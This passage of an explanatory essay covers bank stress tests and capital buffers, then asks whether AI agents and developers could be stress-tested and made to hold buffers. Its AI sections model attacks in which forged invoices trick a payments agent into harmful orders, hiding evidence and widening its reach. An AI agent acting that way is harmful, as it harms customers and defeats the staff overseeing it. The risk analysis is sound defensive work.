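| Capital required on $100bn of risk-weighted assets | $9bn | $7bn |

If shareholders want a return 10 percentage points higher than lenders do, the additional $2bn costs the riskier bank $200m a year. The riskier portfolio would have to earn at least that much more to be the better business. A bank that falls below its requirement can stay open, but the rules limit what it can pay out in dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

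The true cost is probably lower. A bank with more equity is less risky for its shareholders, so they should accept a smaller return. If the gap were 3 points, the charge would be $60m. It could be zero for a while, because both banks in the table already hold 12% and might keep doing so whatever the rule required. The buffer costs a bank money only to the extent that the bank would otherwise pay it out to shareholders or use it to support more lending.

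The 2.5% minimum buffer limits the reward for banks that are already fairly safe. If the safer bank changed its portfolio so that its ratio fell by only one point in the test, its requirement would still be 7%. Most banks may be in this position. In 2026 the combined ratio fell by 1.6 points, and a bank with that result and dividends of 0.5 points would need a buffer of only 2.1% if there were no minimum. Barr thinks 2.5% is about right for most banks outside the group of eight. Banks at the minimum face the same requirement across several levels of risk, much like the payments firms that faced a flat fee. Banks with large trading businesses often have buffers well above the minimum, so the test result still affects their requirements.

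### Did tested banks take less risk?

Large banks hold more capital than they did around the financial crisis. Barr puts their capital ratio at roughly 5% then and 12% or more now, and says the stress tests contributed directly. But regulators around the world also raised ordinary capital requirements after the crisis and added surcharges for the biggest banks, so the increase doesn't show how much the tests contributed.

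Studies of lending come closer because they compare banks by how much the tests affected them. *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced the supply of credit, particularly to relatively risky borrowers. This supports the prediction that tested banks would cut risky lending to protect their capital, over the competing prediction that they would lend more to risky borrowers, who pay higher interest.

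The effect was generally stronger among safer banks and banks that had passed, which fits the pricing explanation less well. If the tests worked mainly by raising costs for fragile banks, the weakest banks should have had the most reason to change. Perhaps the safer banks were better managed and took the tests more seriously. The effect was also stronger for the earlier tests, before the buffer existed. At that time, a bank risked having its dividend plans publicly rejected and its risk management closely inspected, so fear of embarrassment may have mattered as much as the cost of capital.

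Cortes, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020), in *Stress tests and small business lending*, found clearer signs that the tests made risky loans more expensive for banks to hold. The banks most affected by the tests moved small-business lending from riskier markets to safer ones. They mainly raised interest rates where they had branches and so knew the local borrowers, and mainly lent less in risky markets where they had no branches. Total credit to small businesses didn't fall, because other lenders lent more.

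That last finding means borrowers could still get loans, which limits the economic harm from the tests. But some of the risk moved to lenders the tests didn't cover, so the tested banks became safer by more than the financial system as a whole did.

Doerr (2019) found more harm from stress tests by comparing American counties by the market share of tested banks. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced young firms' share of employment by 0.8 percentage points during the recovery, about a third of the average decline in entrepreneurship since 2007. The effect was stronger in industries where founders often borrow against their homes. This can be true even if Cortes and colleagues are right about total credit, because a new restaurant can't switch lenders as easily as an established builder.

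*Stress Tests and Capital Surcharges Are Curtailing Lending to Small Businesses*, published by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group of large banks, argues that the rules make small-business loans too expensive. It cites research that found slower growth in jobs and wages in counties where the four largest banks had a strong presence. Those banks faced many new rules and lawsuits after the financial crisis, so the stress test may explain only part of their retreat from small-business lending.

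Higher capital requirements do not always reduce total lending. Shahhosseini, in *Capital Requirements and Banks’ Behavior*, used the Federal Reserve's rule for choosing which banks to test as a natural experiment. The selected banks met the higher ratios by issuing shares, and their lending grew overall, although they cut credit to some borrowers. The studies' results differ on total lending, but all show that tested banks changed who received it. None of them can establish whether the lost loans were too risky to make or were good loans that a crude model had penalised.

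### What investors charged

Fragility also costs a bank money if it leads investors to demand a higher return. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers (2016) looked for evidence that investors thought banks had become safer. A bank with $4 of equity for every $100 of assets loses a quarter of its equity when its assets fall by 1%. With $8 of equity, it loses an eighth, so its shares should be about half as volatile.

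Sarin and Summers examined share price volatility, option prices, the cost of insuring bank debt and several other measures for large American banks and some smaller and foreign ones. They found little sign that the major banks were much safer than before the crisis, and some signs that they were riskier. Their explanation was that regulators count equity at its book value, the figure in the accounts, while its market value had shrunk relative to the banks' assets because investors had become pessimistic about the banks' future profits.

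Andrew Atkeson and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks* (2018). The market value of bank equity was more than twice its book value during much of the decade before the crisis, and close to book value afterwards. They attributed a large part of this rise and fall to the value of government guarantees. If shareholders and lenders expect a rescue, a fragile bank can look valuable and safe. When that expectation fades, its shares fall and its debt becomes more expensive, even if the bank has improved.

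A rough formula separates the two possibilities. Leaving aside the premium that lenders want for bearing risk, the extra interest they need each year is

s = p × (1 − b) × L

where p is the annual chance that the bank becomes insolvent, b is the chance that the government then rescues its lenders, and L is the share of their money they would otherwise lose. Suppose p is 1%, b is 70% and L is 60%. Lenders need an extra 0.18%. Now suppose the bank becomes half as likely to fail, but the chance of a rescue drops to 20%. They need 0.24%. The bank is safer and pays more.

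Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu tried to measure b in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025). They compared what lenders charged the largest American banks before and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, holding the estimated risk of insolvency constant. Borrowing costs rose substantially, which implied that lenders saw a rescue as much less likely. Meanwhile, regulators had written rules for winding up a giant bank at its creditors' expense. The estimates depend on a model, since nobody can observe the true risk of insolvency or the chance of a rescue.

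Suppose a bank with $50bn of uninsured bonds could cut its annual chance of insolvency from 1% to 0.5%. If lenders put the chance of a rescue at 70%, the improvement saves the bank $45m a year in interest, compared with $120m if they put it at 20%. The expectation of a bailout therefore reduces a bank's reward for becoming safer, much as free government cover favoured the lean payments firm.

Sarin and Summers's results are evidence against treating a capital ratio as a measure of safety, though they don't prove that the reforms failed. The ratio can look healthy while investors think the bank's assets or future earnings are worth much less than the accounts suggest. Tarullo lists the neglect of such market information among the technical weaknesses of the Federal Reserve's stress test.

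### Are crises rarer or milder?

Òscar Jordà and colleagues (2021), in *Bank Capital Redux*, used the balance sheets of banking systems in 17 countries from 1870 onwards and found no link between higher capital ratios and a lower risk of a banking crisis, even though more capital should mean fewer failures. Economies with better-capitalised banks did recover faster once a crisis had begun, because lending resumed sooner.

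Several things could explain why the data show no protective effect from capital. Investors and supervisors may demand more capital when banks are taking more risk, which would hide any such effect. Capital ratios also stayed within a fairly narrow range after the Second World War, so the data can't show what much higher ratios would do. And a run can bring down a bank that still has capital on paper. The finding on recovery is easier to explain, because capital is meant to absorb losses after something has gone wrong.

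Jordà and colleagues studied capital in general, not stress tests, which are too recent to judge in this way. A country with a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year would have about an even chance of going 16 years without one, even if its new rules achieved nothing.

The tested banks came through the pandemic, but it was not a full test of their resilience, because governments gave households and businesses so much money in 2020 that many of the expected loan losses never occurred. Tarullo argues that the stress test, invented in an earlier emergency, had become so routine by then that the Federal Reserve was slow to use it in the new one.

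### When banks measured their own risk

Capital rules can also reward banks for making risk look smaller. Under international rules that Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate gave the loan a lower risk weight, so the bank needed less capital for it. For example, if a bank must hold capital equal to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs $9m for a $100m corporate loan weighted at 100%. If its model halves the weight, it needs only $4.5m.

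*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, uses German loan records to compare loans whose risk weights came from banks' own models with loans still under the older fixed weights. This comparison was possible because banks moved their loans to the models in stages. Default rates on the modelled loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models had predicted. The modelled loans also defaulted more often than the others, although they had lower risk weights.

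Banks charged higher interest rates on the modelled loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had told the regulator and had not just made an honest forecasting error. In a later version of the paper (2022), the understatement was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The rule was meant to make risky lending expensive, but it rewarded banks for producing low risk estimates.

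The American stress test avoids some of this problem because the Federal Reserve runs the loss models itself. In the 2009 test, banks made the first estimates and it was up to supervisors to challenge them. But supervisors' models have errors too, and a bank that finds one can profit from it. Barr's example is "macro hedges", contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. Some banks began to buy them in the late 2010s. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

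The hedges were also short-term, so in a real downturn a bank would have had to replace them just as they became extremely expensive. They protected banks against the test more than against a recession, and supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. Its parent company's capital ratio had looked strong at the end of 2022, at about 12%. The parent then had about $210bn of assets, much of it in long-term bonds and mortgage securities that the bank had bought when interest rates were very low.

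Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 once new bonds pay 4%. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such a loss if it says it will hold the bond to maturity. At the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on bonds held this way were about $15bn, nearly as much as the parent company's equity of about $16bn.

On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42bn the next day, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and asked for another $100bn for the day after. About 94% of deposits were above the government insurance limit, so most customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

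Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. A 2018 law and the rules that followed in 2019 had relaxed requirements for banks of its size. Banks with between $100bn and $250bn of assets generally faced a supervisory test only every second year, and those that had recently reached that size had time to prepare. Because Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly, its first test was not due until 2024.

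Silicon Valley Bank did have to run its own liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet a wave of withdrawals. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), which Barr led, found that the bank failed these tests from the middle of 2022 and that managers then switched to less conservative assumptions. They had already changed their assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made the bank's interest rate risk look smaller. Supervisors knew of many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to force it to fix them.

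The official capital test would probably not have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem anyway, and the bank might have passed comfortably a few months before it collapsed. The test's 2022 scenario was a recession in which interest rates fell, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The rules also let banks of its size leave most unrealised losses on bonds out of their capital ratios.

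After the failure, the government protected every depositor, including those with balances above the insurance limit, but not the parent company's shareholders or bondholders. The rescue doesn't contradict the study by Berndt and colleagues, which concerns lenders to the very largest banks. But wealthy depositors at other banks may have learned that they don't need to check whether a bank is safe, in which case banks gain little from being careful.

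The gap remained in 2026, when the scenario again had interest rates falling, with the ten-year rate down 1.8 percentage points to 2.3%. The Levy Economics Institute argues that the test counts the extra income banks earn from high rates but misses much of the resulting fall in the value of their bonds. The projected fall in the combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, the smallest since the buffer began. This was due to higher projected revenues rather than lower projected losses.

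The Federal Reserve has also tried other scenarios. Under Barr, who took charge of supervision in 2022, it examined how banks would fare in a recession with high inflation, and how they would fare if large nonbank firms that trade with them failed. The results did not affect capital requirements. A bank exposed to one of these dangers might face questions from its supervisor, but it did not have to hold more capital because of it.

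### Should banks know the test in advance?

Large banks have long complained that the stress test is opaque. In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would open its models to public comment and make buffers less volatile, citing changes in administrative law, which governs how agencies make binding decisions (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Banking groups still sued it that month. The resulting disclosure proposals went forward in October 2025 on a vote of six to one, according to *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) in the ABA Banking Journal, which is published by one of the groups that sued.

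In February 2026, the Federal Reserve decided to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027 while it reviewed comments on the models, so the 2026 test set no new buffers. Barr (2026) voted against the freeze because it left requirements based on outdated risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*). Loan balances at the tested banks had grown by about 10% in 2025, with credit cards and business loans growing most. If a bank added unusually risky loans that year, its buffer would not reflect them until 2027.

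The Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of the bank's two latest tests, both of which will have used models that the public has had a chance to criticise.

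The Federal Reserve expects its stress test changes to cut the yearly volatility of banks' capital requirements by about half without much effect on their overall level, according to 鲍's report on a Chinese news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. Barr, who again cast the only vote against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and with it the banks' resilience. Earlier in the year, the large banks had all passed the annual test and then announced record payouts to shareholders.

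The banks have a serious argument for openness, because a test result can oblige a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital, and a company would normally expect to see and challenge the reasoning behind such a demand. Outsiders may also find mistakes. A Federal Reserve (2025) statement in favour of the proposals said that public comments would help improve the models and scenarios, and that openness would give banks more confidence that the test was fair. Michelle Bowman, the governor now in charge of supervision, also supported the proposals.

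Predictability can also strengthen an incentive, because a bank can't respond to a charge it can't foresee. If the buffer jumps for reasons unrelated to the bank's own decisions, managers learn to treat the increase as bad luck and keep some spare capital in case it happens again. For a safer portfolio to pay, managers have to know whether a loan will raise their requirement before they make it.

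Barr answers that banks already know enough for that. The Federal Reserve describes its models every year and phases in any important change over two years. In his view, publishing everything would be like handing out exam questions in advance. Suppose the published model projects a 6% loss on two kinds of loan, but one kind would really lose 10% in a recession. Borrowers pay more interest on the riskier kind, so every bank that reads the model can switch to it and earn more without holding extra capital. The banks would also end up with the same bad loans, so they would be more likely to get into trouble together.

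Public comments might expose the mistake, but the banks, which are best placed to notice it, will object when a model exaggerates their losses and stay silent when it understates them. Barr fears that requirements will drift downwards over time if the Federal Reserve corrects only the errors that banks report. Academics and campaign groups can point out where models understate losses, though they lack the banks' detailed loan records. There is also some support for Barr's claim that consultation slows the test down, since the models stayed largely unchanged in 2026 while the Federal Reserve considered the comments.

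Barr cites as a precedent the official stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that support the American mortgage market. That test became a fixed formula and missed the growing danger before 2008, when the government had to take control of both companies. Tarullo makes a similar point about the stress test for banks. It had already become predictable before the latest changes, because banks pressed for steadier payouts and agencies naturally prefer routine. It uses one severe scenario, though nobody knows what will cause the next crisis, and it leaves out the damage that banks do to one another in a crisis.

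Averaging seems the less harmful of the two changes. If a bank's results swing between 3% and 5% while its risk stays the same, an average of 4% is a better guide to that risk. But when risk really changes, averaging delays the adjustment. Suppose the safer bank in the table switches to the riskier portfolio. Under the old rule, its requirement would rise from 7% to 9% after the next test. With averaging, it would rise to 8% and reach 9% a year later. On $100bn of risk-weighted assets, the bank would need $1bn less capital for that year, saving $100m at the higher of the two costs used earlier. A bank that becomes safer must also wait a year for its full reward. The Levy Economics Institute worries most about a general rise in risk, when requirements would lag at every bank at once.

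### Separating the test from the capital requirement

Barr would rather stop using the stress test to set banks' capital buffers. Banks would instead hold a fixed buffer under ordinary rules, and the Federal Reserve would raise that amount to replace the capital lost by the change. The legal reason for publishing the models would disappear, so supervisors could vary the scenarios freely, run several each year and look for weaknesses that no bank had prepared for. Tarullo reluctantly leans the same way. He thinks the best system in principle would still use the test to set the buffer but make the test much less predictable. However, he doubts that any Federal Reserve board could sustain that system against the banks' lobbying and changes of president.

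The main drawback of a fixed requirement is that banks would no longer pay more for being fragile. If both banks in the table faced a requirement of 8%, each would hold $8bn, and the $200m-a-year difference between them would disappear. Risk weights would still differ between mortgages and corporate loans, but not between a cautious corporate lender and a reckless one. Barr accepts that requirements would fit individual banks less well. He would add a charge for trading risks and let the Federal Reserve impose a higher requirement on a particular bank in exceptional cases. Tarullo adds that both the banks and the Federal Reserve might give less attention to a test that no longer had automatic consequences.

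Supervisors would still publish each bank's results, and investors could use them to charge the weaker bank more. Investors would have a reason to do so only if they expected to bear the losses themselves.

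## Could AI agents be stress-tested and made to carry buffers?

A bank stress test examines a bank's finances and helps set the buffer of capital it must hold. With AI, the term covers several different proposals. Supervisors could test whether banks would withstand a shock caused by AI, and British regulators have begun work on this. Testers could examine AI agents themselves to see how much harm they would do under attack or in unusual conditions. Governments could also make AI developers hold capital against the harm their models might cause. These capital requirements, and stress tests that would set a charge for an AI agent, are still only proposals.

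### Testing banks against AI shocks

In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) stress-test banks for market shocks driven by AI. More than three-quarters of British financial firms already used AI, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*, and the MPs thought the authorities were waiting too long to act. *AI in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, notes that the committee can't impose legal obligations, so the regulators were free to decline.

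In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, denied that the Bank was waiting but agreed that stress tests were valuable. She said it was studying scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy, and would use them in its wider stress tests. It was also adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber security and operations, and working with authorities abroad to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might buy or sell together.

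The FCA promised less. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises its reply, listing meetings with industry, a "sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI, and a review of AI's effects on retail finance, but no stress test.

The most definite plan involves the Bank of England's test of whether financial firms could keep services running through a serious disruption. The 2026 round covers the failure of a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish general findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 round will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate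 or high impact on their risks within two years.

A test of market turmoil is less certain. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but officials had made no decision. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies as part of a global recession.

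Unlike the American stress test, CORST is voluntary and its results are exploratory. It gives banks information about their weaknesses but doesn't set their capital requirements, so a bank that does badly doesn't have to hold more capital as a result.

That information could still prevent harm by prompting safeguards outside the agent, which are sometimes cheaper. Suppose a test showed a bank that it would accept a flood of false orders from the payments agent in the running example, and the bank then limited how many orders any customer could send in an hour. If limits like this cut the harm from an accident from $500m to $50m, the hedged design would prevent only $0.45m of expected harm a year. The hedge costs $2m, so the lean design would be the better choice for society as well as for its owner.

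Under existing rules, British regulators could also directly oversee the services that AI companies provide to financial firms, if the Treasury designated those companies "critical third parties". The MPs wanted it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year.

Breeden has since suggested that existing rules may not be enough. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said in June, quoted in Euronext's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank was considering switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI models malfunctioned, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic services. By November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was warning that recent incidents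 had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both singly and in groups. But the cyber risk guidance that the Bank and the FCA consulted on that autumn would only explain existing rules.

### Estimating the harm one agent could do

A bank can estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapt this formula to AI agents:

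Expected harm ≈ chance of a harmful action × severity × reach

The chance of a harmful action depends on how many steps the agent takes before a person checks its work. If each step has a chance h of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.01%, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 and 63% over 10,000. It grows more slowly than the number of steps because a run with several harmful actions counts only once. The formula also assumes that every step is independent and equally risky, which is a rough approximation for a payments agent, since sending money can do far more damage than reading an invoice.

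Severity is the size of the loss minus the part that is recovered. The recoverable share is the chance of noticing the action in time multiplied by the chance of then reversing it. For example, if staff notice 80% of wrong payments in time and can reverse 75% of those, they recover 60% of the money on average. Reach is how much the action can affect, such as the number of accounts or records. Nagaraj and Lee recommend measuring reach under stress, because an attacker may use permissions that the agent has but doesn't normally need.

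An attack can make all three factors worse at once. The attacker tricks the agent into harmful actions, hides the evidence so that staff notice later, and gains access to more accounts. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined effect on a task of 100 steps.

| | Ordinary task | Task under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm at each step | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Chance of a harmful action in 100 steps | 1% | 9.5% |
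| Loss per account before recovery | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Share recovered | 60% | 20% |
| Accounts within reach | 50 | 250 |
| Expected harm per task | about $2,000 | about $190,000 |

No single factor gets more than ten times worse, but expected harm rises about 95-fold. If attackers target 1% of tasks, the average harm is about $3,900 per task, and nearly half of it comes from that 1%. A company that averaged each factor separately and then multiplied the averages would get only about $2,300.

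Nagaraj and Lee found the same kind of error in a simulation of 500,000 customer sessions, with attacks on 3% of them. The true expected loss was 2.1 times the estimate from multiplying averages, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and didn't calibrate them to any real system. The direction of the error is more reliable than its size, because multiplying averages understates the expected loss whenever the three factors rise together.

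### Choosing what to test

A stress test of the two payments services would have to start with an attack or malfunction that might cause the accident, and measure how often it did so under each design. A test that assumed the accident had already happened would show no difference, because the accident costs $500m with either design and the hedge only makes it less likely. If 100 of 1,000 forged invoices made the lean agent flood the banks with orders, and only ten made the hedged agent do so, the results would match the true difference in risk.

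Testers can't list every possible attack in advance, so Nagaraj and Lee emphasise reverse stress testing, which starts from a disaster and works back to the conditions that could produce it. For the payments agent, testers would start from thousands of frozen accounts. That disaster happens only if the agent can send a huge number of orders, the banks accept them, and nobody stops the agent in time. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the disaster, even if nobody had imagined the attack. The method still depends on testers thinking of the right disaster.

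Their simulation also suggests that testing one weakness at a time can miss the most effective attacks. A coordinated attack that made several factors moderately worse pushed every kind of harm to between 1.5 and 2.3 times its limit. Most tests that changed a single factor pushed only some harms past their limits.

Reverse stress testing can also show that a limit is too loose. In the simulation, human review left about a 0.066% chance per session that an irreversible transfer would get through. At that rate, a service with a million sessions a year would let through about 660. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a low probability per session is a poor standard for a busy agent, and that designers should make the worst actions impossible.

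A company that buys an agent may not know enough to run these tests alone. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. Customers may not know about those weaknesses, which the developer may keep confidential. Other risks appear only when companies combine a model with tools and software from elsewhere. A realistic test of the payments agent would therefore need the developer's knowledge of the model and the customer's set-up, including the agent's permissions and spending limits.

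Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a similar scheme for self-driving vehicles. It requires certification for the vehicles and their operators, including what Reed and colleagues call effectively a driving test. They doubt the Act offers general lessons, because such rules are specific to one activity, whereas companies can adapt AI agents to almost anything. A payments agent with a fixed list of tools would be easier to certify than a general assistant, just as it is easier to insure.

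### The case against capital for AI agents

Nagaraj and Lee argue that even with a good test, AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital. One reason is that bank losses and bank capital are both measured in money, whereas an agent might leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in the same session. There is no agreed rate for converting a leaked record into dollars, and choosing one would make a value judgement look like a technical number.

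They see safeguards as the nearest thing an agent has to a buffer, but safeguards aren't interchangeable. A dollar of bank capital can absorb a dollar of loss on any loan, whereas extra staff to review payments can't restore deleted files as a backup can. The benefit of each safeguard is also uncertain and tends to shrink as a company adds more of it.

Their most important reason is that some harm is irreversible. Reserves can replace money a bank loses, but they can't make stolen medical records secret again.

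They would therefore replace the capital requirement with required safeguards. A company would set a separate limit for each kind of harm, then look for the cheapest set of safeguards that stayed within every limit across a range of attacks. It would keep a register of its agents and rank them by how long they run between human checks, how reversible their actions are and how far the harm could spread. A new version of the underlying model would trigger a new review. For the most dangerous actions, the company would deny the agent permission or send the request through a separate process that no agent controls.

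A short calculation shows when they would insist on prevention. Let θ be the smallest loss that a catastrophic action can cause and p its probability. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases is then at least

θ × min(1, p / 0.01)

In their example, θ is $50,000 and p is about 0.59%, so the average is at least about $30,000. The company's limit is $2,500, so the design fails however much the company spends on review or recovery. The cheapest acceptable design blocks about 99% of the catastrophic actions, even though each unit of prevention costs more than three times as much as the other safeguards. This result, like their broader one on irreversible harm, assumes that no review can stop the action in time.

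Required safeguards have a practical advantage over any charge, because a government that knew enough could require the payments firm to add the hedge without precisely estimating the probability of an accident. But if a better model could achieve the same safety for less money, requiring the hedge would be wasteful, whereas a charge based on test results would let the firm choose the cheaper method.

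### What a buffer could still do

Nagaraj and Lee's reasons show that capital can't replace safeguards, but they are weaker reasons against having any buffer at all. Even when money can't undo the harm, a buffer can compensate victims, give owners something to lose, and make a fragile design more expensive to run.

The lack of a common unit is less of a problem for compensation, because courts and insurers already put money values on injuries and lost data. These values are rough and contain moral judgements, but a firm owes its victims money, and the buffer only has to help pay it.

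But a separate buffer is an expensive way to compensate victims in full. Suppose holding capital costs owners 5% a year more than the money earns in safe assets. A $500m buffer would then cost $25m a year, more than either payments service earns. If 100 lean services each held one, they would hold $50bn in total. An insurer covering the same services would need only about $2bn if their failures were independent.

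Making owners put enough money at risk is also costly. Under strict liability, they gain from adding the hedge only if they have at least $222m to lose. A buffer of that size on both designs would cost $11.1m a year, so both services would close.

A buffer works best here by making the riskier design more expensive. The hedge costs $2m a year, which is also what it costs to hold $40m of capital at 5%. The hedged design is therefore cheaper once the lean one must hold over $40m more than it does. The table leaves out any payments after an accident.

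| Annual profit after the cost of capital | Lean design | Hedged design |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $10m | $8m |
| $50m for each design | $7.5m | $5.5m |
| $50m for lean, $5m for hedged | $7.5m | $7.75m |
| $500m for lean, $50m for hedged | −$15m | $5.5m |

The necessary gap falls to $20m if capital costs 10% a year and rises to about $67m at 3%. If owners would also lose the buffer in an accident, they have a further reason to prefer the hedge, and a buffer of just over $33m on the lean design alone would be enough at a 5% cost of capital.

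The rule for setting the buffer can matter as much as the test. Suppose each service had to hold enough to cover its losses in all but the worst one year in 200. The lean service would need $500m, and the hedged service would need nothing, because its accident happens less than once in 200 years. A rule based on the average loss in the worst 1% of years would require $500m from the lean service and $50m from the hedged one, as in the last row of the table. The hedged service would still need a smaller buffer, but the requirement would now reflect the possibility that it causes a $500m accident.

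The simulation by Nagaraj and Lee shows how much the choice of loss measure can change the result. As they added more human review and better recovery to an agent with a $2,500 limit, the loss that only 1% of sessions exceed eventually fell below the limit, but the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions never did. A supervisor who used the first, more lenient measure would have approved a design whose rare losses were far above the limit.

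### Capital for AI developers

Developers could be required to hold more capital for models that are harder to trust. One proposal, using illustrative percentages, would set the requirement as a share of the revenue from each model. A specialised model whose outputs can mostly be proved correct would need 1–3%, and a general model that had passed outside tests would need 5–10%. A highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could check would need 20–35% or more.

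Suppose a developer earns $1bn a year in revenue from a model in the riskiest group and must hold 35% of that, or $350m, as a buffer. If outside tests moved the model into the middle group, which must hold 10%, the buffer would fall to $100m. At a 5% cost of capital, the developer would save $12.5m a year, which is less than five days of revenue. The saving might pay for an audit, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to delay a valuable release by a month.

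Revenue is also a poor guide to potential harm. A developer that gave away a dangerous model would earn nothing from it and so hold no capital against it, while one that sold an expensive but harmless design tool might hold a lot. Proof is an incomplete guide to safety too. Software might prove that a payments agent added up an invoice correctly and sent exactly that amount, even though the invoice came from a thief.

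The comparison with banks also has limits. A bank's capital protects its depositors and other lenders if the bank fails, but an AI developer could harm the public while remaining profitable. A developer's buffer would therefore have to be available to pay claims from members of the public it harms, not just from its creditors.

The buffer would also have to consist of cash or safe assets. Most of a developer's wealth may be the value investors put on its models, and that value could collapse after a disaster. The bids in Character.AI's bankruptcy were a small fraction of its earlier valuation.

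### A surcharge for similar models

None of these buffers would be larger for a firm whose AI systems make the same mistakes as other firms' systems. Regulators could add a correlation surcharge, which would require more capital from firms whose AI systems are likely to fail at the same time.

The 100 hedged payments firms in the earlier example choose between one popular model and ten less reliable ones. If a firm pays $500m after an accident whatever happens to the other firms, the popular model saves it $0.5m a year in expected damages, even when society would be better off with a mixture of the less reliable models. A capital surcharge of just over $10m on each firm that uses the popular model would cost the firm a little more than $0.5m a year, making the alternatives cheaper. The surcharge would have to depend on how many firms used each model, because otherwise all 100 might move to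 the next most popular one.

Research on financial markets gives some idea of how large the shared risk might be. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors who use AI systems with similar information and similar errors. Their measure of how strongly the market amplifies a shock is

r = φ × ρ × β / λ′

where φ is the share of investors who use AI and ρ is how similar the signals from their systems are. β is how strongly prices affect the underlying values that the AI is trying to predict, and λ′ is how far trades move prices. Losses in extreme events are then 1 / (1 − r) times as large as they would be without the amplification. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes those losses 18% to 54% larger.

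They compare this increase with an existing bank buffer that regulators can set anywhere from 0% to 2.5%, although their percentage is a rise in losses and the buffer is a share of risk-weighted assets. If trading losses lowered a bank's capital ratio by one percentage point in a stress test, amplification would lower it by a further 0.18 to 0.54 points. On $100bn of risk-weighted assets, that is $180m to $540m of capital. At a 5% cost of capital, holding that amount would cost $9m to $27m a year, which could be enough to make a trading desk consider a less common model.

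The evidence isn't strong enough yet to set such a charge. Meng and Chen used 99.5 million holdings reported by American investment managers, but they inferred the spread of AI from how similar those holdings had become, and managers may buy the same shares for many other reasons. They found that the results of investors they classified as AI users stayed about equally close together in calm and stressed markets, while other investors' results spread out under stress. This fits their theory, but the data are quarterly and include few crises.

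The model also has a problem with market depth, meaning how much investors can trade without moving prices. In its equations, trades move prices less as AI use grows. Economists would normally call that a deeper market, but Meng and Chen call it shallower.

They also argue that the danger they model needs different remedies than excessive borrowing does. If people stop practising a skill because AI does the work, they may be unable to take over when the AI fails. Extra capital could cover the losses, but it wouldn't bring the skill back. A firm might do more for resilience by having staff make some decisions without AI.

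The Bank of England's simulations of trading agents could eventually provide better evidence. Breeden describes them as research into when these agents copy one another and how to prevent it, possibly by changing the goals firms give them. Her letter doesn't propose a capital charge.

### Amodei's plan for mandatory tests

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stronger controls on developers. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines American legislation that would make the leading developers assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

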